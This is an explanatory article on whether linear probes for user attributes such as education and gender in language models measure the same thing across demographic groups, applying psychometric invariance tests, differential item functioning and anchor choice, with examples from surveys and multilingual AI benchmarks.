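# Do probes for user attributes measure the same thing in every demographic group?

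## What it means for a probe to measure the same thing in two groups

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to predict some property of the input. When that property is a trait of the user, such as age, gender or education, the probe estimates what the model has inferred about the user. Comparing these estimates between groups requires what psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and questionnaires, calls measurement invariance. Roughly, this means that two people with the same value of the trait should be equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they belong to.

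Suppose an education probe gives women lower scores than men across thousands of conversations. The women in the sample may have less schooling. They may instead have as much schooling as the men, but the model infers less from the way they write. Or the model may infer the same amount for both sexes, but the probe gives women lower scores because it relies on a cue (a feature of the text, such as a hobby or a dialect form) that works differently in women's conversations. The gap in scores can't distinguish these cases, but they call for different responses: the first needs no fix, the second requires fixing the model, and the third requires fixing the probe.

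Psychometricians have a sequence of tests to distinguish such explanations. No published study appears to have run the full sequence on probes for user attributes, so existing experiments provide only indirect evidence.

### What a probe reads and what steering changes

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chat models, converts each token of text (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers present at any stage are the model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta whose residual stream holds 5,120 numbers for each token.

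A linear probe takes that list, h, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

A logistic function then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far the conversation's activations lie along it. Chen and colleagues trained probes of this kind for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with one probe for each category within an attribute. One education probe, for example, might separate users with a college education from everyone else.

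It is safer to compare groups by raw score than by probability, which is what a dashboard will usually show. Adding half a point to the raw score raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97. A constant gap in raw scores between men and women will look smaller near the ends of the probability scale simply because of how scores convert to probabilities.

A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to the model's activations h while it produces its answer, at a strength α they choose, so that h becomes h + αv. They can take v from the weights of a trained probe, or subtract the average activation for one kind of example from the average for another. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a consistent change in the model's answers as evidence that the direction influences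 behaviour. A probe alone does not provide this evidence, because it can pick up information that later layers never use, and it can reach high accuracy through features that only correlate with the trait.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, likewise separate the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. They argue that such claims are well defined only for a particular model, place in the network, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. In that sense, women's conversations and men's conversations are two datasets, and a direction found in a mixture of the two is not guaranteed to measure the attribute in either.

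### The user's real attribute and the model's inference

A measure's construct is what it is meant to measure. The construct of a user-attribute probe could be either the user's real attribute, such as how much schooling she has had, or the model's inference about that attribute.

When a model is wrong about a user, a probe cannot match both the model's representation of the user and the user's actual attribute. For example, a model that underrates women might represent a woman with a degree as having stopped at high school. A probe that outputs "high school" describes the model's representation correctly but gets the woman's education wrong. An auditor looking for bias needs this output, and adjusting the probe to match her actual education would hide the bias. A researcher using the same probe to describe the user population needs her actual education instead.

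A little algebra shows where the group can get in. Let E be the user's real education, M the model's inference and S the probe's raw score, and let each depend on the one before it in a straight line:

M = a_g + bE + noise

S = τ_g + λM + noise

The subscript g marks the quantities that may differ between groups. If Δ stands for the women's value minus the men's, the gap in average scores comes to

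ΔS = λbΔE + λΔa + Δτ

The term with ΔE is a real difference in schooling. The term with Δa is the model's tendency to infer less education for women than for men with the same schooling, and Δτ is the difference the probe itself adds. If the construct is real education, λΔa and Δτ both count as measurement bias. If it is the model's inference, only Δτ does, because λΔa is part of what the probe should detect. The same probe on the same dataset can therefore be unbiased under one construct and biased under the other, so aGeneral claim that "the probe is biased against women" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the construct.

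The training labels don't establish whether a probe measures the same thing in two groups. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate conversations with users who had an assigned trait. The labels therefore recorded the instruction that produced each conversation, not a real person's schooling or anything taken from inside the model.

A more basic doubt is whether the probe has found an inference by the model at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little unless we know how well simple inputs would predict the same thing. A text-only baseline, which classifies the wording of the conversation without using a language model, nearly matches the 2024 user-attribute probes. Their accuracy alone therefore can't establish that the model represents its user beyond the words in the conversation. Such a probe might still be a usable measure of real education,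 but the claim that it measures the model's inference would need other evidence, such as a change in the model's answers under steering.

### Meredith's definition

Researchers can ask users about their actual education, but asking the model what it inferred would only give them one more imperfect score. The model's inference is therefore latent in psychometric terms, meaning that researchers see only the scores it is supposed to produce. Psychometricians have long had the same problem with intelligence and depression, and their standard definition of invariance assumes a latent construct.

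It comes from a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits the idea to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. With x for the observed scores, ξ for the construct and g for the group, the scores are measurement invariant if

F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ)

for every combination of values that can occur, where F is the distribution of the scores. Someone who already knows where a user stands on the construct learns nothing more about her likely score from hearing that she is a woman.

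The definition does not require the groups to be equal on the construct. Women in a sample may have less schooling than men even if the education probe is perfectly invariant. Meredith assumes that construct and group are related, since the question would otherwise be trivial. The definition also applies to only one way of dividing people up. Meredith points out that invariance between the sexes does not carry over when each sex is further divided by age, so a probe that is invariant between men and women could still give wrong readings for older women.

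Meredith analyzed the scores of 86 women and 71 men on twelve cognitive tests. The broad abilities behind the tests did not explain all of the sex difference on Information, a test of general knowledge, and Meredith attributed the rest to the men's better education. A reader who treated that test as a measure of ability alone would have mistaken the effect of the men's schooling for greater ability. Meredith suspected that item bias usually arises this way, when a second latent variable, irrelevant to the test's purpose, affects the score. Many variables could affect a probe's score in the same way, because hobbies, occupations and writing style all leave traces in the activations it reads.

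To test for invariance, researchers usually assume a straight-line relation between construct and score:

x = τ_g + λ_g ξ + ε

The intercept τ_g is the expected score when the construct is zero. The loading λ_g is the slope, or how much the score changes when the construct increases by one unit, and ε is the part of the score that the construct doesn't explain. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who object to giving human psychological tests to language models, use the same equation in *Position* and describe the loading as the "signal" of the true trait in an answer. They consider invariance necessary for any valid comparison of measurements between populations.

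An indicator, or item, is one of several observed scores that researchers take to reflect the same construct, and each indicator has its own equation. A questionnaire supplies dozens of indicators, but a probe supplies only one, and researchers can't tell from a single score whether its intercept has shifted. To check, they would need more indicators, such as scores from several education probes trained on different data.

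### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

The usual method, confirmatory factor analysis, fits these equations in each group and then constrains more and more of their parameters to be equal across groups. Each added constraint permits another kind of comparison.

Configural invariance, the weakest level, holds when the same indicators reflect the same construct in each group, even if the sizes of the loadings differ. It would fail if, for example, five education probes rose and fell together across men's conversations but split into two clusters in women's conversations, one following formal vocabulary and the other following mentions of a job. The probes would then measure one thing among men and two things among women, so comparing their scores would be meaningless. Configural invariance alone doesn't justify numerical comparisons between groups, but it has to hold before it makes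 sense to test the next level.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* (Saban, Bryant and colleagues, 2010), which compared US veterans with other dialysis patients, explains that a one-unit change in the underlying factor must go with a comparable change in the item in each group. If the loading of an education probe were 1 for men and 0.6 for women, a doctorate and a high-school diploma would look closer together among women than among men. With equal intercepts, a woman would score 0.4 lower than a man when both are one unit above zero on the construct, and 0.4 higher when both are one unit below, so the average gap between the sexes would depend on who was in the sample.

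Once the loadings are equal, researchers can compare relationships between variables across groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, lists covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients as the quantities that metric invariance makes comparable. For example, researchers could test whether a unit of inferred education lengthens the model's answers as much for women as for men. They still can't compare group averages, because the probe may subtract a constant from every woman's score.

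Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which rules out that constant. People at the same point on the construct then have the same expected score, so a lower average score among women means a lower average on the construct. Interpreting the gap in the education probe as a fact about women, or about how the model represents them, requires scalar invariance. Real instruments often fall short of complete equality, and Saban and colleagues accept partial invariance, where only some parameters match across groups, as a sufficient basis for comparing means.

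Some uses require a stronger condition. Meredith argued that fair selection requires what he called strict factorial invariance, under which the spread of ε is also equal across groups. Suppose a probe sorts users by a cutoff, and its expected scores are the same for men and women but its noise is larger for women. A woman whose expected score is just above the cutoff is then more likely to fall below it than a man with the same expected score, and a woman whose expected score is just below the cutoff is more likely to clear it. Comparing average scores would not reveal these differences.

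### Differential item functioning, impact and anchors

Researchers in educational testing often put the same question one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when people with the same level of the construct have different chances of a given response because of their group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the difference for a yes-or-no item, in log odds, as

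δ + γξ

If γ is zero and δ is not, the DIF is uniform, meaning the item favours one group by the same amount at every level of the construct. If γ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the advantage changes with the level. In the linear model, unequal intercepts are uniform DIF and unequal loadings are non-uniform DIF. An education probe would show non-uniform DIF if it gave women with degrees lower scores than men with degrees, but scored women and men without degrees the same.

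Impact is a real difference between groups in the construct, so what counts as impact depends on the choice of construct. For example, if a model underestimates women's education, the error shows up as DIF in the probe when the construct is users' actual education, but it is impact when the construct is the model's inference about their education.

DIF is not automatically a defect. Wallin and Huang treat a flagged item as a reason to inspect its content, and Saban and colleagues distinguish secondary influences that belong to the construct from nuisance influences that don't. An education probe that responds to familiarity with laboratory work may be detecting part of some people's education, but it is hard to argue this for a probe that responds to football.

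Impact and DIF can produce identical data because a latent construct has no natural zero. If we raise the women's average in the model and lower every item's intercept for women to compensate, the model predicts the same responses as before. To tell impact and DIF apart, researchers put the groups on one scale using an anchor, an item they assume works the same way in every group.

Choosing a biased probe as the anchor can make unbiased probes look biased. Wallin and Huang give an example with five test items, which applies equally to five education probes with yes-or-no outputs. The first three work the same way for women and men, the fourth reads women 0.6 too high in log odds, and the fifth reads them 0.8 too high. A researcher who picks the fifth probe as the anchor will overestimate the women's average by 0.8. The first three probes will then appear to read women 0.8 too low and the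 fourth 0.2 too low, while the fifth will appear unbiased. No amount of data can expose the error, because the correct and mistaken accounts imply the same distribution of responses.

One way around this is to choose the zero point that minimizes the total DIF, which is the median of the five values. Here the median is zero, so the procedure gives the right answer. This works because three of the five probes were sound, which we can't confirm from the responses alone.

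Probes seem unlikely to satisfy this condition. Education probes trained on the same synthetic conversations may well share any stereotypes those conversations contain. If five such probes each score women 0.5 too low, none will stand out from the rest, and a researcher will conclude that the probes are unbiased and that there is a real gap of 0.5 between the sexes. Adding more probes trained on the same conversations would only make this result look more certain. To detect the shared error, the researcher needs evidence from outside the set of probes, such as records of users' schooling if the probes are meant to measure actual education, or the model's behaviour if they are meant to measure what the model infers about education.

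### The trait the probe reads and the trait that divides the users

The target attribute is the trait a probe is trained to predict, and the grouping attribute is the trait that divides users into the groups being compared. When an education probe is compared between men and women, the target attribute is education and the grouping attribute is gender. Discussions of "bias" in probes often conflate the two, but Meredith's definition uses separate symbols for the construct and the group.

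A gender probe might classify 95 per cent of men correctly and 85 per cent of women. That gap may be a serious defect, but it doesn't violate invariance if the construct is the user's real gender. The construct then determines the group, so conditioning on g as well changes nothing, and Meredith's equation holds trivially however inaccurate the probe is. An education probe that gives women lower scores than equally educated men violates the equation.

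The gender probe is a less trivial case if the construct is the model's inference about the user's gender. Invariance then depends on whether the probe gives different scores to women and men to whom the model assigns the same probability of being female, which the 95 and 85 per cent figures do not show.

Separate accuracy figures for men and women do not show whether an education probe measures the same thing in both groups. If the probe misclassifies 10 per cent of each sex, but always overestimates the education of the men it gets wrong and underestimates that of the women, its accuracy is equal even though it places women lower on average than men with the same schooling. Accuracy can also differ when the probe treats men and women with the same education identically. If the women in a sample cluster near the boundary between two categories, where any probe makes more mistakes, accuracy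 will be lower for women.

Invariance tests compare the scores of women and men with the same level of education. Much of the published evidence on user-attribute probes instead concerns errors between categories of the target.

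## What invariance tests have found in questionnaires and AI benchmarks

In questionnaires, loadings match across groups more often than intercepts do. When only the loadings match, researchers can compare how a trait relates to other variables in each group, but not the groups' average scores, which are usually what they wanted to compare. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, found this pattern in four surveys of Black and White Americans.

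### Authoritarianism among Black and White Americans

American surveys often measure authoritarianism with four questions about which quality matters more in a child: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, being considerate or being well behaved. Black Americans pick the authoritarian answers more often than White Americans do, yet they favour more egalitarian policies. Black Americans may be more authoritarian, or the questions may measure something different among them, since a parent who wants a child to respect elders may be thinking of family obligations rather than hierarchy in general.

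The four surveys were the 2008 and 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), the 2016 Nationscape and the 2008 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP). For each survey, Zheng fitted the usual sequence of increasingly constrained models and used a likelihood-ratio test to measure how much each new set of constraints worsened the fit. If the constraints are true, the misfit statistic χ² should rise by roughly one per constraint. In the 2008 ANES, seven constraints on the loadings raised it by only 4.6, so there was no sign that the loadings differed. Five constraints on the thresholds raised it by 59.7. (Yes-or-no questions have a threshold instead of an intercept. It is the level of underlying leaning at which a respondent switches to the authoritarian answer.) The other three surveys gave the same result, with p-values from .096 to .714 for equal loadings and no higher than .001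 for equal thresholds.

Unequal thresholds can produce a gap in average scores between two groups that don't differ in the underlying leaning. Suppose the leaning is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one group switches to "obedience" at 0 and the other at −0.3, 50 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second will choose it.

In most of the surveys, Black respondents needed less authoritarianism than White respondents to give the authoritarian answer, so the raw scores overstated the gap between the two groups. After correcting for this, Zheng still found higher average authoritarianism among Black respondents in both ANES rounds and in Nationscape. In the 2008 CCAP, however, Black respondents needed more authoritarianism than White respondents to give the authoritarian answer on three of the four questions, even though the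 ANES asked about the same qualities that year. A correction estimated on one sample may therefore be wrong for another.

The size of the corrected gap also depends on the anchors, which look weak. Zheng added four to each survey, on subjects such as enjoying complex thinking, optimism, or feelings toward ethnic groups. Their loadings passed the invariance test in all four surveys, but their thresholds failed it in three. Equal loadings alone can't set a common zero point for the groups. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, but elsewhere in the paper accepts that group averages can't be identified without an item whose threshold also matches.

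An anchor also has to measure the construct. In the CCAP, the anchors' loadings among White respondents were all smaller than 0.06, compared with 0.52 to 0.77 for the child-rearing questions, so even a large racial difference in authoritarianism would barely have changed responses to the anchors. In Nationscape, by contrast, feelings toward Latino and Asian people loaded at about −0.8, more strongly than any child-rearing question, so the model may have been measuring coldness toward minorities as much as authoritarianism. Zheng's simulations recover a known gap of 0.2 quite well, but they use anchors that measure the construct and are invariant by design.

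Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance is enough for comparing groups' averages on a construct when questions offer three or more ordered answers, but not when they offer only two, such as yes or no. With three or more answers, researchers can estimate how noisy each group's responses are from the distances between thresholds. With two, extra noise in one group can be mistaken for a difference in thresholds or loadings. The same problem arises when a probe's output is reduced to a label such as "college-educated" rather than reported as a raw score.

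### Fit indices and their cut-offs

The larger the sample, the smaller the difference a χ² test will flag, so in a big survey it can reject invariance over a discrepancy too small to matter. Many researchers therefore rely on fit indices, of which the comparative fit index, or CFI, is among the most common:

CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_0 − df_0)

The subscript M marks the fitted model, and 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the χ² expected from chance alone. A CFI of .95 means that the model removes 95 per cent of the baseline's misfit beyond chance. By convention, .90 is acceptable and .95 is good. For invariance, the change in CFI matters more than its level. A drop of more than .010 from one step to the next counts against the constraints just added.

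Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, applied this rule to people who didn't exist. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to impersonate British men and women of given ages and fill in a 25-item questionnaire about their confidence with information technology. They then compared 153 simulated men with 178 simulated women:

| Constraint | CFI | Change |
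|---|---|---|
| None (configural) | .954 | – |
| Equal loadings (metric) | .953 | −.001 |
| Equal intercepts (scalar) | .932 | −.021 |

The loadings easily pass the test of invariance between the sexes, but the intercepts miss the limit by a factor of two. Cipriani and colleagues still counted invariance as supported because a CFI of .932 is acceptable on its own, although it failed by the rule they had adopted. On some items, GPT-4o-mini evidently gave different answers for men and women with the same overall confidence. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 dashboard probes, because Chen and colleagues trained them on users who were also made up by a language model.

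The rule is useful only if the starting model fits. On another questionnaire, about noticing climate change in daily life, the CFI for simulated men and women fell from .827 with no constraints to .640 with equal intercepts. The drop is huge, but the model already fit poorly at .827. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found a similar failure at the configural level when they compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The five personality factors that organise human answers did not appear in the language models' answers, and the language models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Comparing their average "extraversion" with people's would therefore have been meaningless.

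A fit index also does not measure how far off a group comparison is. One badly biased item among 25 may hardly change the CFI, and a bias shared by every item, such as the one in the five education probes trained on the same conversations, does not change it at all.

### AI benchmarks in different languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for DIF with language models as the test-takers and languages as the groups. They gave 102 models the 250 maths word problems of the MGSM benchmark in eleven languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in seven languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

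Their analysis assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the logistic function. If the models do worse in Telugu across the board, that counts as lower ability in Telugu. A question shows DIF when it becomes harder or easier than this overall change predicts.

Dhar and colleagues first estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and used these to put each language on the same scale as English. They then measured how far the difficulty of each remaining question had shifted, and tested these shifts while holding the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent.

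On average, 48.3 per cent of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8 per cent of the tested MMLU questions showed DIF relative to English. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 21 per cent in Spanish to 69 per cent in Swahili. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting a question right in English, a shift of 1.14 logits changes that chance to about 76 or 24 per cent in the other language, depending on the direction of the shift. Across both benchmarks, Dhar and colleagues report an average change of 22 percentage points, and of 38 points for the questions that showed DIF.

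These rates exclude the anchors, which were the most stable questions. If all 63 MGSM anchors are sound, the rate for the whole benchmark is nearer 36 per cent. Errors in estimating difficulty also inflate the average shifts, which count the size of each shift but ignore its direction. The analysis could also miss DIF entirely if translation made every question harder, including the anchors, because the change would show up as lower ability.

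A high rank correlation is poor evidence that individual items are unbiased, because questions can keep much the same order of difficulty while the distances between them change. Science questions kept their order across languages better than questions in other subjects, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that they are more stable. But STEM also had the highest rate of DIF of any MMLU subject area, at 45.1 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for the humanities.

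The results for loadings also differed from those in the authoritarianism surveys. In this kind of model, the counterpart of a loading is discrimination, or how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. On MGSM, the rank correlation of discrimination between languages averaged about 0.10. Between two random halves of the models in the same language, it was about 0.61, so noisy estimates can't explain most of the disagreement between languages. The DIF test assumes that all questions discriminate equally, so some apparent shifts in difficulty may be changes in discrimination.

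The models' rankings stayed fairly stable despite all this. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the MGSM questions by their difficulty in one language, then used those questions to rank held-out models in another language. The ranking correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking from the full benchmark. This is to be expected, because a question that is unusually hard in Swahili is hard for nearly every model, so it hardly affects their order within Swahili, though it does affect the comparison of Swahili with English. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a test of cultural values. Twenty models kept broadly the same order across roles and topics, while their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. An education probe could likewise rank people correctly within each gender and still misstate the gap between women and men.

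### Whether valid comparisons need invariance

Some researchers think invariance tests disqualify too many good measures. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue this about international surveys of values in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. They attribute much non-invariance to scales having a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in a country answers 9 or 10 out of 10, answers to different questions have little room to vary together, and the loadings will differ from those of a country near the middle of the scale, even if people in both countries understand the questions identically.

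For the same reason, a failed test on a probe's probabilities may be weak evidence about the probe. But this is a reason to use a suitable scale, such as raw scores for probes. For questionnaires, factor models with thresholds, like Zheng's, allow for a limited set of answers.

Welzel and colleagues also argue that non-invariance has no practical consequences as long as a measure correlates with other variables as theory predicts. Welzel had argued more bluntly in an earlier reply to a critic, published by Rudnev (2016) as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that scholars who insist on "internal coherence" throw out constructs with strong "external linkages".

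Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that these external checks assume the scores are comparable. Poortinga and co-authors, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, add that the expected correlations can themselves be biased, and support this with simulations and with earlier research on intelligence and response styles. Welzel and colleagues restate the argument from arithmetic in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

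Meuleman and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument when only two groups are compared. Subtracting half a point from every woman's education score would not change its correlation with vocabulary among women, so strong correlations within each sex can't rule out a constant bias between them. Welzel's approach is more convincing with dozens of countries. Random biases would weaken the correlation between countries' average scores and, say, their political institutions, so a strong correlation suggests that the biases are small or happen to correlate with the institutions. This check doesn't work for men and women because there are only two averages to compare, and any two points lie on a line.

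The two camps also disagree about what a survey index is. Welzel considers measures of values formative, and Meuleman and colleagues object. In a formative measure, the items make up the construct, as income and schooling might make up an index of social class, so they needn't correlate in the same way everywhere, or at all. In a reflective measure, the construct produces the answers. A probe meant to read a model's inference about a user is reflective, because the inference is supposed to exist in the activations whether or not anyone trains a probe, so probe researchers can't easily use the formative defence.

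Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue against requiring invariance at all. Scalar invariance, they point out, means that the gap between groups is the same on every item once loadings are taken into account. But an average gap can be meaningful even if the gap is wider on some questions, just as a drug's average effect can be meaningful even if the drug helps some patients more than others. Invariance would guarantee the same gap whichever items a researcher used, but Robitzsch and Lüdtke consider this irrelevant when the questionnaire is fixed. And if an item that differs between groups is a legitimate part of the construct, removing it makes the measure worse.

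This is a good argument for an established school test, where experts have chosen the questions to define what pupils should know. It applies poorly to probes because there is no agreed set of education probes, and a researcher could train another on different conversations or at a different layer. If the gap between men and women depends on which probe the researcher trains, averaging over an arbitrary handful doesn't give the gap a clear meaning. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still want evidence that the items are equivalent, for example that a translation is accurate, and they regard invariance tests as a useful way to find suspicious items.

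### Partial invariance

When the scalar model fails, researchers usually settle for partial invariance. They find the items responsible, let those items' loadings or intercepts differ between groups, and keep the rest equal. The items kept equal serve as anchors and determine the estimated gap between group averages. The items allowed to differ still help measure differences between people within each group.

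The method assumes that a few items are biased and most are not. Robitzsch and Lüdtke doubt that this is common. In their experience with cognitive tests, the shifts usually look more like a bell curve, with many small biases in both directions and no clear set of unbiased items to use as anchors. The assumption can change the result. In the earlier example, three of the five education probes are sound and two overestimate women's education by 0.6 and 0.8. If men and women are in fact equally educated, partial invariance frees the two outliers and finds no gap, while giving all five probes equal weight produces a gap of 0.28 in women's favour. Five probes are too few to establish which assumption about the biases is right.

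With more than two groups, partial invariance can also leave each pair of groups with a different set of anchors. The gap between younger and older women might then depend on one set of probes and the gap between older women and older men on another, so the two gaps wouldn't be fully comparable.

Some critics would rather compare groups without requiring invariance. *The mismeasure of culture*, a 2025 preprint, prefers openly non-invariant scores to partial invariance when comparing societies, and notes that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt compared simple averages of trust questions with more elaborate factor scores for 39 European countries and found the country results practically indistinguishable. This suggests that the choice between the two scoring methods made little difference,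 but both sets of scores come from the same questions and would share any bias in them. Using probes is also closer to selecting individuals than to comparing countries, because a chatbot that adapts to a user's inferred education acts on one person's score.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest treating disagreement between items as a further source of uncertainty in the gap. A common formula divides the standard deviation of the item shifts by the square root of the number of items. For the five probes this gives 0.17, so the estimate becomes 0.28 give or take about 0.34, which is compatible with no gap. But if all five probes had the same bias, the formula would give an uncertainty of zero.

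## How to run the tests on a probe or a steering vector

Psychometricians' factor models for questionnaires apply to probes almost unchanged, because a probe's score is a weighted sum of activations. If researchers know how a group's average activations change with the construct, they can calculate the probe's intercept and loading for that group. Getting data that allow a fair comparison between groups is harder.

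### Intercepts and loadings in activation space

Suppose the activations of users in group g who stand at level ξ of the construct average

m_g + ξ·d_g

Here m_g is the group's average at ξ = 0, and d_g is the direction and distance that the average moves when the construct rises by one unit. If ξ is 1 for users with a college degree and 0 for everyone else, m_g is the average activation of the group's non-graduates and m_g + d_g that of its graduates. A probe with weights w and constant b gives these users an expected score of

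w·(m_g + ξ·d_g) + b = (w·m_g + b) + ξ(w·d_g)

This is the factor-analysis equation for an indicator, with intercept τ_g = w·m_g + b and loading λ_g = w·d_g. Groups A and B have equal loadings when w·(d_A − d_B) = 0 and equal intercepts when w·(m_A − m_B) = 0.

Invariance therefore depends on both the probe and the model. Having a degree might shift the activations differently for men and women, but a probe could still have equal loadings if the difference between d_A and d_B is at right angles to its weights. Another probe on the same model, with the same accuracy, could have unequal loadings.

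The straight line is an assumption that holds automatically when ξ has two levels, since a line fits any two averages, but researchers would have to check it for years of schooling. They can't check it by measuring a probe's accuracy. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use nearly the same equation for image models, without the groups. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained random network about 100 units wide, even though such networks bend the variables into a curved surface. One test they recommend instead is training the probe in one condition and evaluating it in another, which here would mean training on men's conversations and testing on women's.

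Loadings can differ even if the model responds to evidence in the same way for everyone. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance depends partly on the share of inputs that contain any demographic evidence. Suppose that, among people with a degree, all of the men's conversations contain evidence of it but only half of the women's do, and that this evidence moves the activations by d whenever it is present. The average movement is then d for men and d/2 for women, so the loading is half as large for women.

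### How the training data tilt a probe

In many datasets the target attribute and the grouping attribute are correlated. Let p₁ be the share of men (group A) among the graduates in the training data, and p₀ their share among the non-graduates. Subtracting the average activation of the non-graduates from that of the graduates gives

Δμ = p₁d_A + (1 − p₁)d_B + (p₁ − p₀)(m_A − m_B)

The first two terms are the effect of a degree, averaged over men and women. The last term is the difference between men and women without a degree, and it enters whenever men are over- or under-represented among graduates.

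The simplest probe uses Δμ as its weights. A linear discriminant uses w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, so directions that vary a lot within a class get less weight. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) interpolate between the two probes and note that logistic regression approaches the simpler one as its regularisation gets stronger.

Take a training set in which 80 per cent of the graduates and 20 per cent of the non-graduates are men. Suppose a degree moves the activations by the same vector d in both sexes, and d is perpendicular to m_A − m_B. Suppose also that both vectors are twice as long as the standard deviation of the noise, which is the same in every direction. The simple probe then has a loading of 4 and an intercept 2.4 higher for men, so being a man raises the score 60 per cent as much as a degree does. With the linear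 discriminant, it raises the score 37 per cent as much, because the spread between the sexes within each class counts as noise. Tilting the probe towards m_A − m_B improves accuracy on any test set with the same correlation between sex and education, so the tilted probe will score better in a routine held-out evaluation.

Balancing the data makes p₁ equal to p₀, which removes the last term. The intercepts can still differ if the direction for having a degree overlaps with the direction from women to men. For example, formal writing might move the activations along both directions.

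### Removing the group direction

Researchers can equalise the intercepts after training. With u = m_A − m_B, they subtract from the weights whatever part lies along u:

w′ = w − (w·u / u·u)u

The new weights are perpendicular to u, so w′·m_A = w′·m_B. But the loading changes as well:

w′·d_g = w·d_g − (w·u)(u·d_g) / (u·u)

If w = d and the cosine between d and u is 0.6, subtracting the component along u from w lowers the loading by 36 per cent. The shorter weights also reduce the noise in the score, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by only 20 per cent. If d_A and d_B overlap with u to different extents, the subtraction can also make equal loadings unequal.

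Researchers should estimate u by comparing men and women with the same education. The plain averages of the two groups differ by m_A − m_B + π_A d_A − π_B d_B, where π is the share of graduates in each group. If the men in the sample have more schooling, this difference contains part of the education direction, and removing that difference deletes some of the real gap.

Removing even a careful estimate of u can be a mistake for an auditor, because when ξ is users' real education, u includes any tendency of the model to underrate women.

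An alternative is to correct the text rather than the weights. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a document against a version that a language model has rewritten to remove the signs of the construct. For an education probe, a perfect rewrite would take ξ to zero and leave everything else about the user unchanged. The difference between the two scores would then average ξλ_g, so the intercept cancels but a difference in loadings remains. It is unclear whether a language model can remove the signs of a woman's education from a conversation without also changing how feminine it sounds.

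### The sequence of tests

The data should have equal numbers of men and women at each level of education. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) uses a similar design, with 2,500 synthetic dialogues spread evenly over the combinations of gender, race and class. Even with equal numbers, the cues can still differ by gender. If most of the women with degrees are teachers and most of the men with degrees are engineers, occupation is still tied to gender among graduates, so occupations should also be balanced between men and women at each level of education.

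Researchers could then train four education probes to serve as indicators, each on conversations where a different kind of cue reveals the user's education: a stated fact (such as having finished a master's degree), vocabulary, topic or occupation. Every user in the test set needs a score from all four probes. Three indicators are too few to test the structure, because a one-factor model with three indicators has as many parameters as there are variances and covariances to explain, so it normally fits perfectly. A fourth indicator leaves two degrees of freedom in each group.

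It is an open question whether such probes would measure one thing. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested models' behaviour rather than probes, and found that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. The configural test checks whether the probes measure one thing by fitting a one-factor model to the four scores separately in each group. If the model fits the scores for men but not those for women, the comparison ends with this test.

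If the factor model fits both groups, researchers constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts. With four indicators and two groups, each step adds three constraints. At each step, they check how much the fit worsens, using the change in χ² or CFI.

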